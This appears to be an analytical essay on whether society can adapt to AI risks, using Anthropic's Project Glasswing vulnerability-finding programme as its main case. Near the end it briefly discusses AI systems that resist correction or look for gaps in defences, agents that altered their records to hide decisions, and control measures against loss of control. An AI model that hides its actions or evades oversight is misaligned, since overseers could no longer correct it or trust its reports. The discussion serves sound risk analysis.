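On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans. It decided not to release the model to the public. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

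Mythos Preview's first discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. The model found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced the project.

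Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical.

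The partners have fixed far fewer flaws than they have found. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches, about seven for every hundred flaws. The partner data come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check most of this. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details, and that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

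### Finding is faster than fixing

More information is public about the open-source part of the project. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the people who maintain the software, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually have to fix a flaw before its details become public. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

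The 90 days for those early reports passed long ago. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's records as of 2 November. Since September, the number of findings had risen by nearly 12,000 to 37,966, while the number of fixes had risen by only 15 to 217. VulnCheck says this looks like "a staggering failure".

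That comparison is too harsh, because the 37,966 findings aren't all flaws. Anthropic counts as a finding every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. A fairer comparison uses only the flaws that maintainers know about. Based on the figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed about 5,080 distinct flaws reported to maintainers, who had fixed 4 per cent of them. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since VulnCheck found 442 official vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, but even 442 fixes would be less than a tenth of the flaws reported.

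The quality of the reports is part of the problem. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the first 23,019 candidates and confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws. The 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so the share of real flaws may be lower among the rest. Mythos also tended to overrate severity. Of eight published flaws that it had rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers. To exploit one of the others, an attacker would first have needed a highly privileged internal password. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports in November and found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other six were minor.

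A maintainer has to investigate a false alarm before dismissing it, so finding more possible flaws can even delay fixes for serious ones. The software company in He and colleagues' study hit the same bottleneck when its developers wrote code faster than people could review it. Companies that fix their own code seem to do better than open-source projects, which usually depend on volunteers for fixes. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which may help more than another scan would.

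VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but successful defence would also leave few flaws exploited, because attackers have less use for a flaw that maintainers have already fixed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare these flaws with similar unfixed ones that attackers were equally likely to find.

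### How long did the head start last?

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. OpenAI was probably quicker. Five months after Glasswing began, it started rolling out GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability had worried it in August. It is less clear whether an open-weight model has caught up. A lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early spring, around or shortly before Mythos was announced.

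Schneier denies that there was a head start, because he thinks other models were just as good at finding flaws. The evidence for an advantage is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Help Net Security describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in two. But Anthropic designed and ran the test, compared its own models, and removed protections that a real attacker would have to get past. The head start may therefore have been several months for exploiting flaws and close to nothing for finding them.

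The head start went to relatively few organisations. Glasswing had about 50 partners at first and added about 150 in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need such tools. A small company benefits from Microsoft's fixes to Windows only if it installs them, and nobody else will fix the software it wrote.

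Glasswing is good evidence that defenders can use an adaptation buffer to find flaws on a huge scale. But it does little to support the premise that society can put defences in place about as fast as the dangers arrive, at least where volunteers do the work.

### Can defence keep up with attack?

By October, Anthropic had moved on to Claude Mythos 5.1, while open-source maintainers still hadn't fixed thousands of the flaws the project had found. Critics of adaptation expect that each new generation of AI will usually arrive before people have dealt with the last. Bernardi and colleagues share the concern, and Toner says she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

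Defenders of adaptation reply that AI will also speed up the fixing of software flaws. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. Anthropic argues that if most flaws are caught before release, software will end up much safer than it was before AI, and that the dangerous period is the transition. But according to an article on the legal and security website Lawfare, AI so far helps much more with discovering flaws than with developing patches, and administrators still have to install each patch while keeping their systems running for users.

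Attack may also be easier than defence, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. If defenders fix 90 of them, the attacker still has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The last nine fixes therefore reduce the risk more than the first 90, and they may be the hardest to make. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic used a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, to take complete control of a machine in under a day for less than $2,000.

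The calculation makes defence look harder than it often is, since one flaw is rarely enough for a serious attack. Firefox, for example, keeps web pages in a restricted environment that an attacker has to escape separately. Defenders can also see their own code, and a fix protects every computer that installs it. Which side has the advantage probably varies between systems and could change as AI improves.

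Biology seems less favourable to defenders, because nobody can patch the human body within two weeks. But some biological defences don't require anyone to know the threat in advance. A good mask or air filter works against a new airborne virus, and a government can stockpile masks for years. Some kinds of adaptation therefore shouldn't be judged by how hard it is to fix software.

### Harms that allow no second attempt

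People usually adapt by trial and error. They made roads safer by studying crashes, each of which harmed only a few people. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Bernardi and colleagues accept that adaptation is especially difficult if even a brief failure to control a danger causes permanent damage.

The best reply is to prepare before the first disaster, which requires a reliable warning. Toner thought that AI companies' own tests had already provided one for models that help novices make known viruses, and that the buffer for that capability had begun. A researcher who led such tests at OpenAI, also writing for Lawfare, says that society can no longer count on AI being too weak to be dangerous, and asks what will happen when a model with these abilities becomes widely available. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI didn't increase the number of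 novices who finished the core tasks, suggests that the warning came early, which makes it more useful but also easier to ignore.

The case for adaptation is weakest for AI systems that resist correction. Adapting means taking the capability as given and preparing for it, much as engineers build a sea wall for a flood of a certain height. Unlike a flood, a capable AI might look for gaps in the defenses. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger, because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

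Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples. They suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, auditing AI systems, and removing harmful ones from powerful positions, much as regulators break up companies. These measures work better against an AI that makes bad decisions openly than against one that hides them, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack sometimes tried to do by altering their records. The paper also recommends making sure AI systems do what people want even where humans can't supervise them. By the paper's own definition, this isn't adaptation, because it changes the AI rather than the society around it.

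Still, many defences against human attackers would also hinder a hostile AI. It would have more trouble taking over computers whose owners had fixed security flaws, and more trouble obtaining a virus if laboratories screened their DNA orders. These measures could limit what such an AI achieves before people notice, though they can't make it safe.

### Slowing down in order to adapt

The main advocates of adaptation also accept limits on AI itself. Bernardi and colleagues call such limits "a crucially important component of risk management" and worry that readers will take their paper as a reason to neglect them. Toner favours delaying the wide release of dangerous capabilities, as long as nobody expects the delay to last forever. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin proposed that governments be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an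 emergency, to give people time to prepare.

Glasswing, the largest attempt at adaptation so far, depended on slowing deployment, because defenders had a head start only while Anthropic held the model back.

Slowing the spread of a capability gives defenders more time to prepare for it, while slowing the frontier reduces how often new capabilities appear. If a capability appeared in April and open-weight developers will match it in October, stopping all frontier training in May wouldn't necessarily delay them, though it might if they rely on copying frontier models. It would, however, keep new dangers from adding to the defenders' backlog. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every three months, each takes six months to defend against, and defenders can handle only one at a time. They fall behind by one more capability every six months. If the frontier moves at half the speed, they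 keep up.

The two approaches conflict in some ways. If developers had stopped before training Mythos, defenders couldn't have used it to find old flaws, some of which attackers might have discovered anyway. Lawfare notes that holding back a model also delays its benefits. Holding it back also gives the developer a lot of power, because someone has to decide who gets protection first. Anthropic and the American government together vet applicants for its least restricted level of access, which may not reassure a hospital or power company in a country that has poor relations with the United States.

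Extra time also achieves little if nobody uses it. In the illustrative example, delaying the spread by two months removes the exposure only if defenders start at once. If they wait until attackers have the capability, they are exposed for six months however long the delay was. Similarly, slower AI development would give open-source maintainers longer to work through their reports, but somebody would still have to pay for more maintainers.
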